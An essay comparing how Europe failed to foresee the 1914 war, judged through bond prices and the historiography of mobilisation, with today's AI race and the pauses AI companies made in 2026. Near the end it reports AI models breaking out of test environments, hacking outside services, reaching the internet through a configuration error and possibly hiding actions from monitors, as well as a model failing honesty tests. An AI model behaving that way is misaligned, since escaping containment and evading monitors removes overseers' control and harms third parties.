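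Armies had plans as well. The German general staff had worked out how to fight France and Russia at the same time. But planners also prepare for things they don't expect, so a plan shows only that somebody thought a war possible. In 1936 the governor of the Bank of England secretly told his officials to prepare for war, and described this as a normal precaution against an emergency "never likely to happen".

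The usual example of complacency is Norman Angell, the British journalist who published *The Great Illusion* in 1910. The illusion was that a country could enrich itself by conquest. Angell argued that modern wealth depends on credit and trade, which an invader would wreck by trying to seize them. If a foreign battleship sailed up the Thames, he wrote, investors would dump the aggressor's bonds, and the aggressor's economy would suffer instead of Britain's.

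Ferguson summarises this as the claim that war had become an economic impossibility. A reader could easily take that for a forecast that war would not happen, but governments can start unprofitable wars. Angell himself complained about this misreading in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912), where he denied ever having said that war was impossible and said he thought it extremely likely.

*The Paradox of Diminishing Risk (Perception) in a Dangerous World* (Ferguson, 2005) makes a fairer criticism, that the illusion was Angell's own belief that financial ties would deter the German general staff. Angell did hope that governments would be less willing to fight once they understood the cost. That hope failed, but his years of campaigning to change governments' minds about war are not evidence that Europe was confident of peace.

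There is overwhelming evidence that Europeans knew a great war was possible. None of it shows what they thought in June 1914, because an 1887 prediction that gave no date for the war applied equally to 1890 or 1905.

### How a bond price reveals fear of war

Bond prices can help establish the date because newspapers printed them every week and the people who set them stood to lose money if they were wrong.

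The main British government bond, the consol, paid £2.50 a year for ever on each £100 of face value. Someone who bought it for £74 earned an annual return, or yield, of 3.38 per cent (2.50 divided by 74). At a price of £69.50, the yield was 3.60 per cent. Because the payment was fixed, the yield rose whenever the price fell.

War hurts bondholders because a government at war may default or pay them in money that inflation has eaten away. It will also borrow heavily, and the flood of new bonds lowers the price of the old ones. When investors think war has become more likely, they offer less. As a rough rule:

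fall in price = rise in the probability of war × share of the bond's value that a war would destroy

Bloch expected a war to reduce the price of securities by 25 to 50 per cent. If an investor expected the 25 per cent fall and raised their estimate of the chance of war from 5 to 15 per cent, they would pay 2.5 per cent less for a bond.

Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, used prices and editorials from the financial press of the time to measure how political events changed investors' expectations. He found that such events moved prices in London, the world's largest market, much less between 1881 and 1914 than they had between 1843 and 1880. In the ten years before the war, even the crises over Morocco and the Balkans had hardly any effect.

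The weekly yields for the summer of 1914, which Ferguson took from The Economist, look like this:

| Government bond | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| French | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Russian | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austrian | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| German | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |

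Bond yields did not react to the assassination of 28 June. Austrian yields jumped in the week to 17 July, several days before Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia. British, Russian and German yields hardly moved until the final week before the war.

People close to the decisions sold first. The Hamburg banker Max Warburg began reducing his commitments straight after the assassination, and the Vienna stock exchange started to slide on 13 July. On 18 July the Kaiser asked that the Hamburg shipowner Albert Ballin be told Germany might mobilise, and two days later Hamburg's main banks were taking steps against a panic.

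London noticed later. The earliest English-language report Ferguson could find that treated the crisis as a financial danger appeared on page 19 of The Times on 22 July. That day Lord Rothschild, who was as well connected as any banker in the world, told his Paris relatives that Serbia would back down unless Russia supported it, and that Russia was inclined to stay quiet. The crisis reached London on 27 July, when German banks began withdrawing deposits. Consols fell from above 74 to 69.5 on 29 July. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January.

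### How far to trust the prices

A flat yield shows only that investors' fears were not changing, because a steady fear of war might have been part of the price all along.

The Russian figure is exactly 4.13 per cent for eight weeks running, more likely because the bond seldom changed hands and the newspaper kept printing an old price than because nobody's opinion of Russia changed. The table also conflicts with figures Ferguson reports elsewhere. It shows almost the same French yield on 31 July as on 17 July, but he reports that French bonds lost 7.8 per cent between 18 July and 1 August, while Russian 4 per cent bonds lost 8.7 per cent and German bonds lost 4 per cent. The two sets of figures may come from different exchanges, some of which were closing.

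It is also very hard to turn a fall in price into a probability, because the answer depends on how much investors expected to lose in a war. The Russian bond fell by 8.7 per cent. If its owners expected a war to destroy half its value, the fall implies that they thought the chance of war had risen by about 17 percentage points. If they expected to lose a quarter, it implies a rise of about 35 points. Another Russian bond was still only about 9 per cent below its pre-crisis price in December, and anyone who had expected so small a loss must have thought war almost certain by 1 August.

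Markets might also have been calm for reasons unrelated to politics. Ferguson suggests that national bond markets were becoming more separate, which would make London prices less sensitive to foreign news, though he thinks this can't explain the slow reaction in July 1914. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* contrasts two possible explanations for the low yields on poorer countries' bonds: lenders may have been responding sensibly to better protection for creditors, or they may simply have grown overconfident.

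Bond prices did react before the Second World War, which is a good reason to take the calm before 1914 seriously. German bonds in London began falling almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began falling in 1935. In October 1938 The Economist wrote that hardly anyone in the City could have failed to consider a war in recent weeks, whereas 1914 had been "a bolt from the blue". So bond prices could reflect investors' fear of a European war, although by the 1930s investors had already lived through one.

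The economist Hélène Rey, commenting on Ferguson's 2008 paper, doubted that such prices could reveal much about the chance of war. Ferguson had four cases, each with different circumstances, and the same warning signs can appear for other reasons. Between March 2003 and March 2008, for example, the futures price of lead rose by 564 per cent and that of wheat by 314 per cent, and no world war followed. Rey is right that commodity prices should not be used to estimate the probability of war. But the July 1914 evidence is different because it is a lack of price movement, and it agrees with Rothschild's letters and the French teachers' replies. Together they make a strong case that few people expected a general war that summer until very late.

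Investors' surprise doesn't show that the war was unlikely, because they were missing crucial facts. Germany had promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 July, and neither government announced it. A banker in London who didn't know this could reasonably think war unlikely, while someone who did know had reason to think it quite likely. Ferguson comes close to concluding that the war was unlikely when he reasons that it cannot have been highly probable beforehand, or more people would have seen it coming. He adds that investors' surprise suggests most traditional explanations of the war are fatally flawed, but the causes of a war can be at work without investors knowing about them.

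### Whether anyone expected a war on that scale

By the last days of July, those in charge understood that a general war would be ruinous. On 23 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the Austrian ambassador that such a war would bring a complete collapse of European credit and industry. The next day he warned the German ambassador of revolutions like those of 1848. Rothschild wrote on 31 July that the calamity would exceed anything ever seen. The Economist foresaw losses of life too great to count.

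It is less clear how long they expected the war to last. The economist John Maynard Keynes assured the social reformer Beatrice Webb on 10 August that it could not go on for more than a year. He reasoned that most of the world's wealth was equipment that was useless for fighting, and that the powers would have to make peace when the usable part ran out. In November the French finance minister, Alexandre Ribot, expected the war to be over by July 1915. Such expectations have become known as the short-war illusion.

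In 2008 Ferguson called the short-war illusion more widespread among financiers than among soldiers. But in 2020 he found little evidence that the City expected the war to be over by Christmas, and suggested that the bankers' gloom may help explain why Keynes clashed with them. Both could be true if financiers, like Keynes, underestimated the war's length by a year or two but did not expect it to end that soon. At least one eminent soldier, Moltke, had warned the public in an 1890 speech against expecting a quick victory.

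Investors underestimated the political consequences more than the fighting. In 1885 The Economist had mentioned bankruptcy and revolution in Russia as possibilities, but this made no difference to the price of Russian bonds. In December 1914 a buyer would still have paid about 91 per cent of the pre-crisis price. The Bolshevik government stopped paying in February 1918, and by the 1930s the bonds were almost worthless.

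Engels and The Economist should not get too much credit, because people remember their predictions for having come true and have little reason to reprint the confident forecasts of 1887 that failed. Judging fairly how well people foresaw the war would require a sample of forecasts chosen without regard to whether they came true.

### Improbable, avoidable and unforeseen

Historians usually explain the war by looking back from its outbreak for causes, and they find so many that the war seems inevitable. A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* runs from a chapter called "The Last Years of British Isolation" to one called "The Outbreak of War in Europe", with growing hostility and the Balkan Wars in between. A reader who already knows the ending will find it hard to imagine that the next crisis could have ended without a general war, as earlier ones had.

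*An Improbable War?*, a collection of essays edited by Afflerbach and Stevenson (2007), challenges this account, especially the idea that the war was inevitable. The essays grew out of a 2004 symposium at Emory University. A review, also titled *An Improbable War*, states their basic premise more bluntly: the war should not have happened, so what went wrong?

These claims need separate evidence. A war with a 70 per cent chance of breaking out is neither inevitable nor improbable. To show that the war was avoidable, a historian has to find a point at which someone could realistically have acted differently. To show that it was improbable, the historian needs some idea of how often similar crises ended peacefully. Evidence that people did not expect the war, such as the bond prices, does not show either by itself. Whether Europe's leaders chose the war or lost control of events is a separate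 question.

Ferguson's conclusion about what people knew is sensible, whether or not he is right about the causes. He writes that before July 1914 people knew a great war was possible but could not attach a probability to it. He compares investors to people who live on a fault line, who know that an earthquake could come and roughly what it would do, but think about it less the longer the ground stays still.

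### The same questions about AI

In 2026, the possibility of an AI disaster is well known, and even the heads of several AI companies support a slower pace. If a disaster followed, people would have been warned of the danger without knowing when it would come, as they were before the war of 1914.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People at the AI companies talk about much earlier dates. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for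 an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry.

These statements conflict less than they appear to. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so OpenAI could build its automated researcher on schedule and still be years away from meeting it. A company's target is not a forecast, and a company raising money has a reason to announce an early one. Neither side gives a date for a disaster, which could come before AGI or never.

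The forecasts make it easier to say what would count as a surprise. If AGI by the institute's definition arrived in 2030, it would come twenty years before the median expert's date. But a median leaves half of the probability on earlier dates, and some of that may fall before 2030. We could look up how unlikely each forecaster had thought such an early arrival was. We can't do that for the war in 1914, because hardly anyone wrote down a probability.

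Opinions about the scale of AI's effects vary even more widely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) summarises published views ranging from muted effects on economic growth, through material abundance, to human extinction. With views this varied, somebody will turn out to have been right whatever happens, as Engels was, but that will not show that people in general saw it coming.

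### What interest rates say about AI

Economists have tried to find out what investors believe about AI, much as Ferguson did for the war. Björkegren describes how Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People save to have more later. If they expect AI to make them very rich, they have less need to save, and if they expect it to kill them, they have no use for the savings. Either way they save less and try to borrow more, which pushes interest rates up.

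In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance that everyone dies, and expected growth multiplied by a number for how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If that number is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year adds 8 percentage points to the rate, which would be hard to miss. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that long-term real rates do tend to be higher where people expect more growth.

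An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue that investors thought transformative AGI improbable. If they had expected it, for good or ill, interest rates should have been high. That may have been a fair reading of investors' beliefs in 2023, but it isn't reliable evidence about AI itself, because investors can miss what is coming. The consol yielded slightly less on 17 July 1914, weeks before Britain entered the war, than it had before the assassination.

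A more recent paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), looks at changes in US government bond yields instead of their levels. It covers 30 major releases by four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that a crowd of forecasters took as a sign of faster progress. This suggests that investors may take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy.

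Yields fell, which is puzzling because the simple theory says that belief in either abundance or extinction should raise them. The falls were also large. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, they added up to about 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25 per cent. In a standard model, falls of that size imply that investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points, or their forecast of consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 points. It would be odd for investors to react to steadily better AI by expecting less from it.

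Andrews and Farboodi note in their earlier abstract that a new technology can also affect rates by making growth more uncertain, and people who feel less sure of the future may want more safe bonds, which lowers yields. A post written with Kung and Paron, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, casts doubt on lower expected growth as the full explanation. On either account, the falls in yields could be a response to AI without being bad news about it.

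Björkegren then found that the pattern depends on which releases one counts. Most of the models in the original study were closed, meaning the company keeps their inner workings to itself. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point for closed models and rose by about a tenth for open ones. With all releases pooled, the effect was roughly zero.

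Open and closed models use much the same underlying technology, so it is hard to see how news about AI's capabilities could move yields in opposite directions. Investors may believe that the two kinds of model will spread the gains differently, or that firms will borrow more to make use of the open ones. Or the release dates may coincide with other events that moved bond prices. The studies also disagree about why yields move. Andrews and Farboodi tie the falls to news of faster progress, while Björkegren found no meaningful difference between cases where forecasters had moved the date of AGI earlier and cases where they had moved it later. The studies use different samples, both of them small.

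Bond prices are weaker evidence about AI than about July 1914. We know that investors in 1914 feared war, and prices moved within days as it approached. With AI, nobody knows which outcome a change in yields reflects, or whether fear would raise or lower them in practice.

Markets may also fail to react to a risk of extinction. Ferguson suggested that they barely reacted to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because a nuclear war would have been so terrible that there was no point in preparing a portfolio for it. Rey answered that people who really believed the world might end would run down their savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the same reasoning to AI, and it is right in theory. But it requires many people to believe in the danger strongly enough to spend their pensions, and fear of a 2 per cent chance may not be enough to make them do it.

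The timing of the war in 1914 was unforeseen, and so, for most investors, were the revolutions and defaults that followed. But Europeans had read about the danger of a great war in newspapers and novels for a generation, so citing 1914 to show that disasters come out of nowhere gets the history wrong. It more accurately shows that people who have lived with a known danger for years can fail to notice when it becomes immediate. In early July, the killing at Sarajevo looked like the start of one more Balkan crisis, and the earlier ones had passed without a general war.

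## Checking whether leaders lost control in 1914 and whether AI developers could

Historians still disagree about why the crisis of July 1914 led to a general war when earlier Balkan crises had not. In the account people most often apply to AI, nobody chose the war. The generals' plans depended on speed, so each government had to start its own plan as soon as a rival did, and after that nobody could stop. The blogger robertsdavidn compares mobilisation to a software program that, once running, was "in charge of the generals". He thinks the generals and their rulers lost their agency much as people fear losing it to AI.

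This is a mechanism argument, so it works only if leaders in 1914 lost control. Most of them had more choice than the story implies, and the German government took a risk that it understood. It is safer to claim only that some leaders hurried because they believed a day or two could decide the war. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or delayed training in 2026, so AI companies in a race can stop, at least for a while. That is much weaker evidence about what governments can do.

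### War by timetable

To mobilise, an army had to call up its reservists, equip them and carry them to the frontier, and only railways could move so many people quickly. Paul Ham's *War by train timetable* reports that German planners calculated they would need 20,800 trains. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* describes railways as central to mobilisation across Europe. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor went further in *War by Timetable* (1969), concluding that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen.

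Step by step, the reasoning is roughly this:

- Staff officers had fixed the train movements years in advance, and nobody could rewrite them in a few days.
- No army wanted to be ready later than its enemy, so one mobilisation set off another.
- Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and it planned to attack France first, through Belgium. For Germany, mobilising therefore led straight to fighting.
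- So a quarrel over Serbia spread to western Europe because the plans left no smaller option.

Two episodes seem to bear this out. On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Its generals then told the ministers that no plan for this existed, and that improvising one would wreck any later mobilisation against Germany. Two days later Russia mobilised against both. In Berlin, when the Kaiser asked to send the whole army east, the chief of the general staff told him that it could not be done. (This was Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the field marshal who had warned of a long war in 1890.)

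In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera recounts both episodes but thinks people have made too much of Russia's plans. On 29 July Germany openly warned Russia that it would respond even to a partial mobilisation. It then apparently decided to attack after learning of the partial mobilisation, before it knew about the full one. If so, a more flexible Russian timetable would not have kept Germany out of the war.

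Van Evera also suggests that Russia's officers prepared no smaller plan because they thought a partial mobilisation would be dangerous and did not want civilian ministers to be able to order one. For the same reason, they may have exaggerated how hard it would be to improvise. Direct evidence of their thinking is scarce, so this is partly guesswork. But if he is right, the generals used the plans to limit what ministers could do, which is different from losing control of the plans.

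### Why moving first seemed to pay

Van Evera's own explanation starts with what he calls the cult of the offensive, the mistaken belief among armies and governments across Europe that attackers had the advantage. By 1914 rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, wrote about the same bias in the same issue of the journal International Security.

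Some of the reasoning behind it was very bad. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and everyone fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more. But in both cases they fire twice as many bullets as the defenders. Foch also ignored that the defenders can lie in a trench while the attackers cross open ground.

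A belief like this makes governments hurry. Van Evera says the temptation to go first depends on how secretly a country can act, how far acting first would shift the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, going first has no advantage. The cult of the offensive exaggerated how much territory was at stake, which made a small head start look valuable.

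Two governments can both want peace and still mobilise. In an example with invented numbers, each government gets 10 if both wait and peace holds. If only one mobilises, it gets 6 and the other, caught unprepared, gets 0. If both mobilise, each gets 4. Waiting is then better on average only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to wait too. If the value of going first rises from 6 to 8, that likelihood must be above 67 per cent. Neither government wants war any more than before, but a weaker suspicion that the other will mobilise is now enough to make it do the same. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which is a further reason for suspicion.

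Some leaders in 1914 did talk this way. General Joseph Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. The Russians remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilised near their border in 1912 without their noticing, and they hoped to do something similar. Their foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, seems not to have realised that the army would have to post the mobilisation order in the streets. His officials were stunned when the German ambassador brought one of the red mobilisation notices to the ministry.

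Governments detected most secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Van Evera calculates that going first could gain a country at most two to four days. By Joffre's figures, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles of territory in that time, a large loss but far less serious than losing the war.

There is also evidence on the other side. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, once said that Germany could afford to mobilise two or three days after Russia. The Germans apparently did not think anyone could mobilise in secret, although they hoped to surprise the Belgian fortress of Liège. France delayed its full mobilisation until Germany had sent ultimatums to both France and Russia. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

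In a pre-emptive war, one side attacks first because it fears the other will attack within days. Van Evera also thinks the war was partly preventive, in that Germany and Austria-Hungary preferred to fight before they grew weaker. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and was building railways towards Germany. According to the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke asked him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon because Germany could still win one. Jagow was recalling the conversation after the war, when he had reason to shift the blame. But on 18 July 1914 he wrote to an ambassador that he did not want a preventive war, though Germany should not shirk one if it came.

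A government can respond to a danger that is three years away with diplomacy, new defences or nothing at all. If such a danger was Germany's main reason for taking the risk, the speed of the railway timetable explains little about its decision.

### Whether Germany wanted a war

The German historian Fritz Fischer held Germany mainly responsible for the war. He argued that trouble at home and fear of Russian rearmament, due for completion in 1917, gave its leaders a strong reason to fight early. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows how much of this is still in dispute. Marc Trachtenberg thinks Fischer read too much into his documents and that domestic politics did not drive Germany to expand. He agrees that Germany fought a preventive war, but finds similar thinking in Russia and France.

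Trachtenberg also doubts Taylor's account that military timetables overwhelmed diplomacy. If they had, the powers should have been negotiating seriously beforehand, but he finds remarkably little discussion of what a settlement might contain. Germany and Austria-Hungary seem to have considered nothing milder than a local war against Serbia. Russia and France gave little thought to terms that would punish Serbia but leave it independent.

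Trachtenberg's other reason is that governments often make concessions only when they fear a war, so the danger that the timetables created might also have produced a deal. He thinks this helps explain why Germany showed interest in a political solution only at the very end. It also suggests that leaders understood what mobilising could lead to. Trachtenberg takes Russian and French deceit about their preparations as a sign that they knew the risk.

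Two replies in the same collection defend more of the case against Germany. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, while Russia and France mobilised because they correctly believed that war was only days away. Stephen Schuker adds that talk of preventive war in Russia and France came mostly from soldiers, who had little power there, and that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn on them. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, still thinks the German leaders' fear of Russia was not unreasonable. A stronger Russia might have attacked Germany later, but Schuker is right that this possibility is a weak reason to start a war.

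People often cite Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) for the idea, suggested by its title, that leaders stumbled into disaster. Trachtenberg instead uses the book to argue that Austria-Hungary had real grievances against Serbia. If so, Russia's support for Serbia, and France's for Russia, threatened something Austria-Hungary could not easily give up, and the crisis was a conflict of interests rather than an accident, even if nobody wanted it to end as it did. Copeland's objection still applies, because a government may have a good complaint against a neighbour and still prefer a much larger war than the complaint justifies.

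Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, uses newly available evidence to reject outright the idea that leaders lost control. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and expected it to be long and bloody. In his account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, and fear that their enemies would move first did not drive them to attack. This is hard to reconcile with some of Van Evera's evidence. In early August the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, and during the crisis the Bavarian ambassador reported that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. The Kaiser's speech is poor evidence of what the government expected, because he was addressing soldiers leaving for war, but the ambassador's report is harder to dismiss. Snyder disputed Lieber's conclusions in an exchange published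 as Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

Still, Lieber and Van Evera both think Germany made a decision, and they disagree less about its choices than about its reasons. Van Evera thinks Germany preferred fighting France and Russia to keeping the peace, provided that Britain stayed out, and that it tried to calm the crisis once it learned that Britain might fight. He never claimed that Germany mobilised in a panic about being second. He attributes its choices to fear and a false belief in easy conquest, while Lieber attributes them to ambition.

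Political scientists have used 1914 to build general theories about how fear makes rivals dangerous to each other. Lieber says that several of the main theories came largely from this war, and that scholars then tested them against the same war. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, call this a potentially serious problem. Someone who warns about an AI race by citing both the theory and the events of 1914 may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

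The debate is unlikely to end soon. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of argument in which no consensus has lasted long. But the view that the war was an accident is the weakest of the competing accounts, because even scholars who disagree about nearly everything else accept that Germany knowingly risked a great war.

### How the lesson changes

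Each explanation of the war leads to different advice about AI.

| What decided 1914 | Advice for rival governments | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid plans and haste | Build in delays and points at which leaders can stop | Waiting periods before a company uses a new model |
| A belief that going first would win | Make preparations visible, and show that a short lead is worth little | Outside inspectors, and honest estimates of what a lead is worth |
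| A government that wanted war, or was willing to risk it | Deterrence | Making sure that nobody expects to gain by using AI to attack |
| Diplomacy that started too late | Discuss terms before a crisis | Negotiating limits while no country is about to reach them |

Some of this advice conflicts. A delay gives a government that wants a war more time to prepare for it. Deterrence may restrain such a government but frighten one that wants peace. If Germany fought because it expected to be weaker in 1917, its rivals' threat to become much stronger by then encouraged it to fight sooner. In the same way, a country that promises to have unbeatable AI within three years gives its rival a reason to act before then.

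Deterrence might not have worked even if Germany did want a war, because a threat deters only someone who judges the consequences roughly correctly. Van Evera includes Britain's failure to deter Germany among the causes of the war that the cult of the offensive made worse. But *What can international relations theory learn* (Richard Ned Lebow, 2014) argues that recent research on 1914 causes serious problems for deterrence theory too, partly because leaders overestimated their ability to predict events and control risks.

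Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a rule close to the advice in the table's first row. On 30 November 2026, he called for a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable model to help improve the next one. For the first 14 days after training any model, the company could not use it for research into greater capabilities. Safety work would have some exemptions. UA.News' Chinese edition, in *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that he compared the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The proposal makes sense if the danger is haste, but 1914 gives little reason to think that haste is the only danger. The rule also would not stop a government that ignored it.

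### The same steps in AI

**Speed of decision.** Westad and others expect AI to leave leaders less time in a crisis. Whether leaders then lose control of the decision depends largely on what happens by default when time runs out. In 1914, generals treated each day without a response as a loss, so uncertainty pushed them towards mobilising. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the opposite default for the company's own systems. If automated monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. A military commander with 30 minutes to decide whether an attack is real may instead be expected to respond unless the alarm is shown to be false.

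Van Evera's three conditions for a reward for moving first apply to AI almost unchanged. They are whether a developer can get ahead in secret, how much more capable its systems would be as a result, and what it could win with them. The second is the most worrying, because a model that helps to build its successor could turn a small lead into a large one. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

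That rating doesn't show that a few weeks' lead would be decisive. A rival a month behind can use its own models in the same way, and a government would still have to turn better software into a way to win a war. But officials who believe a month's lead is decisive will behave as Joffre did over a day's delay, even if their reasoning is no better than Foch's.

**Commitments that are hard to reverse.** A half-finished mobilisation left an army in confusion near an enemy frontier, whereas a company can stop a training run and restart it later, losing only money and time. The analogy is therefore weaker for training than for almost anything else that AI developers do. But a company cannot take back a model that it has let anyone download, or a copy that thieves have stolen.

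**Misreading of rivals.** In 1914 Joffre became convinced that Germany had been secretly carrying out its preparations for seven days. Outsiders also find it hard to judge what an AI company is doing. OpenAI has proposed publishing a measure of how well its models predict text, as a rough guide to their intelligence, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparison difficult. In a pilot review in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes. If invited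 experts cannot quickly confirm a company's claims, a rival government has even less evidence for judging them.

The comparison between mobilisation and software also hides a difference in what "losing control" means. In 1914 it would have meant that governments could not stop a sequence of human actions, whereas AI developers can also lose control of the system itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Railway timetables could be too rigid, but they could not find ways around restrictions as these models did. We can learn more about this kind of failure from security tests than from anything that happened in 1914.

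### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the two leading American AI companies each stopped something important, although people often say that a company in a race cannot stop because its competitors would overtake it.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller-scale training and tests | Training has resumed |
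| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Security tests, using teams of AI agents | Resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of new models | Abandoned; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next flagship model, from November until at least January | Smaller-scale internal research | Still on hold |

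(Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results.)

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. *Path to Astra*, which it published in September, reports that it restarted its largest run on 28 August. Less than a month later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped again.

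During that second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, exploiting previously unknown flaws and reaching the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company made repairs and resumed training. OpenAI had called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

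Anthropic's delay is different because no safety incident caused it, according to Amodei. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns first. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

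These decisions refute the claim that no one in a race can stop. OpenAI's first pause is particularly good evidence because it came before any public agreement among competitors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September. OpenAI had stopped a month earlier without knowing whether anyone would join it.

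But the pauses were short and partial, and they don't show that competition no longer puts pressure on developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", both to raise the industry's standards and to prepare for similar systems developed elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it abandoned the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, though the timing may be a coincidence.

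OpenAI also does not appear to have lost its position by stopping. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay. A broker had recommended them that day and they had joined a major index, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but investors did not panic. A harder test would be a pause that a company kept up while it watched a rival pull ahead.

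Both companies say that voluntary restraint has limits. Researchers at OpenAI want the industry to agree on common safety rules, because otherwise careful companies will lose to careless ones. Amodei wants Congress to legislate. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. The American government could remove that legal obstacle and then enforce a common rule on every company under its jurisdiction.

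No one could do the same for the United States and China. A company that pauses for six weeks can expect its country's army and courts to keep protecting it, but a government that pauses a military programme may believe it is endangering the country. A government also has much more reason than a company to hide what it is doing. In 1914, governments tried to conceal four of the five early moves that Van Evera thinks mattered most. None of the pauses involved a state's weapons programme or a Chinese company, so they are weak evidence about how either government would behave.

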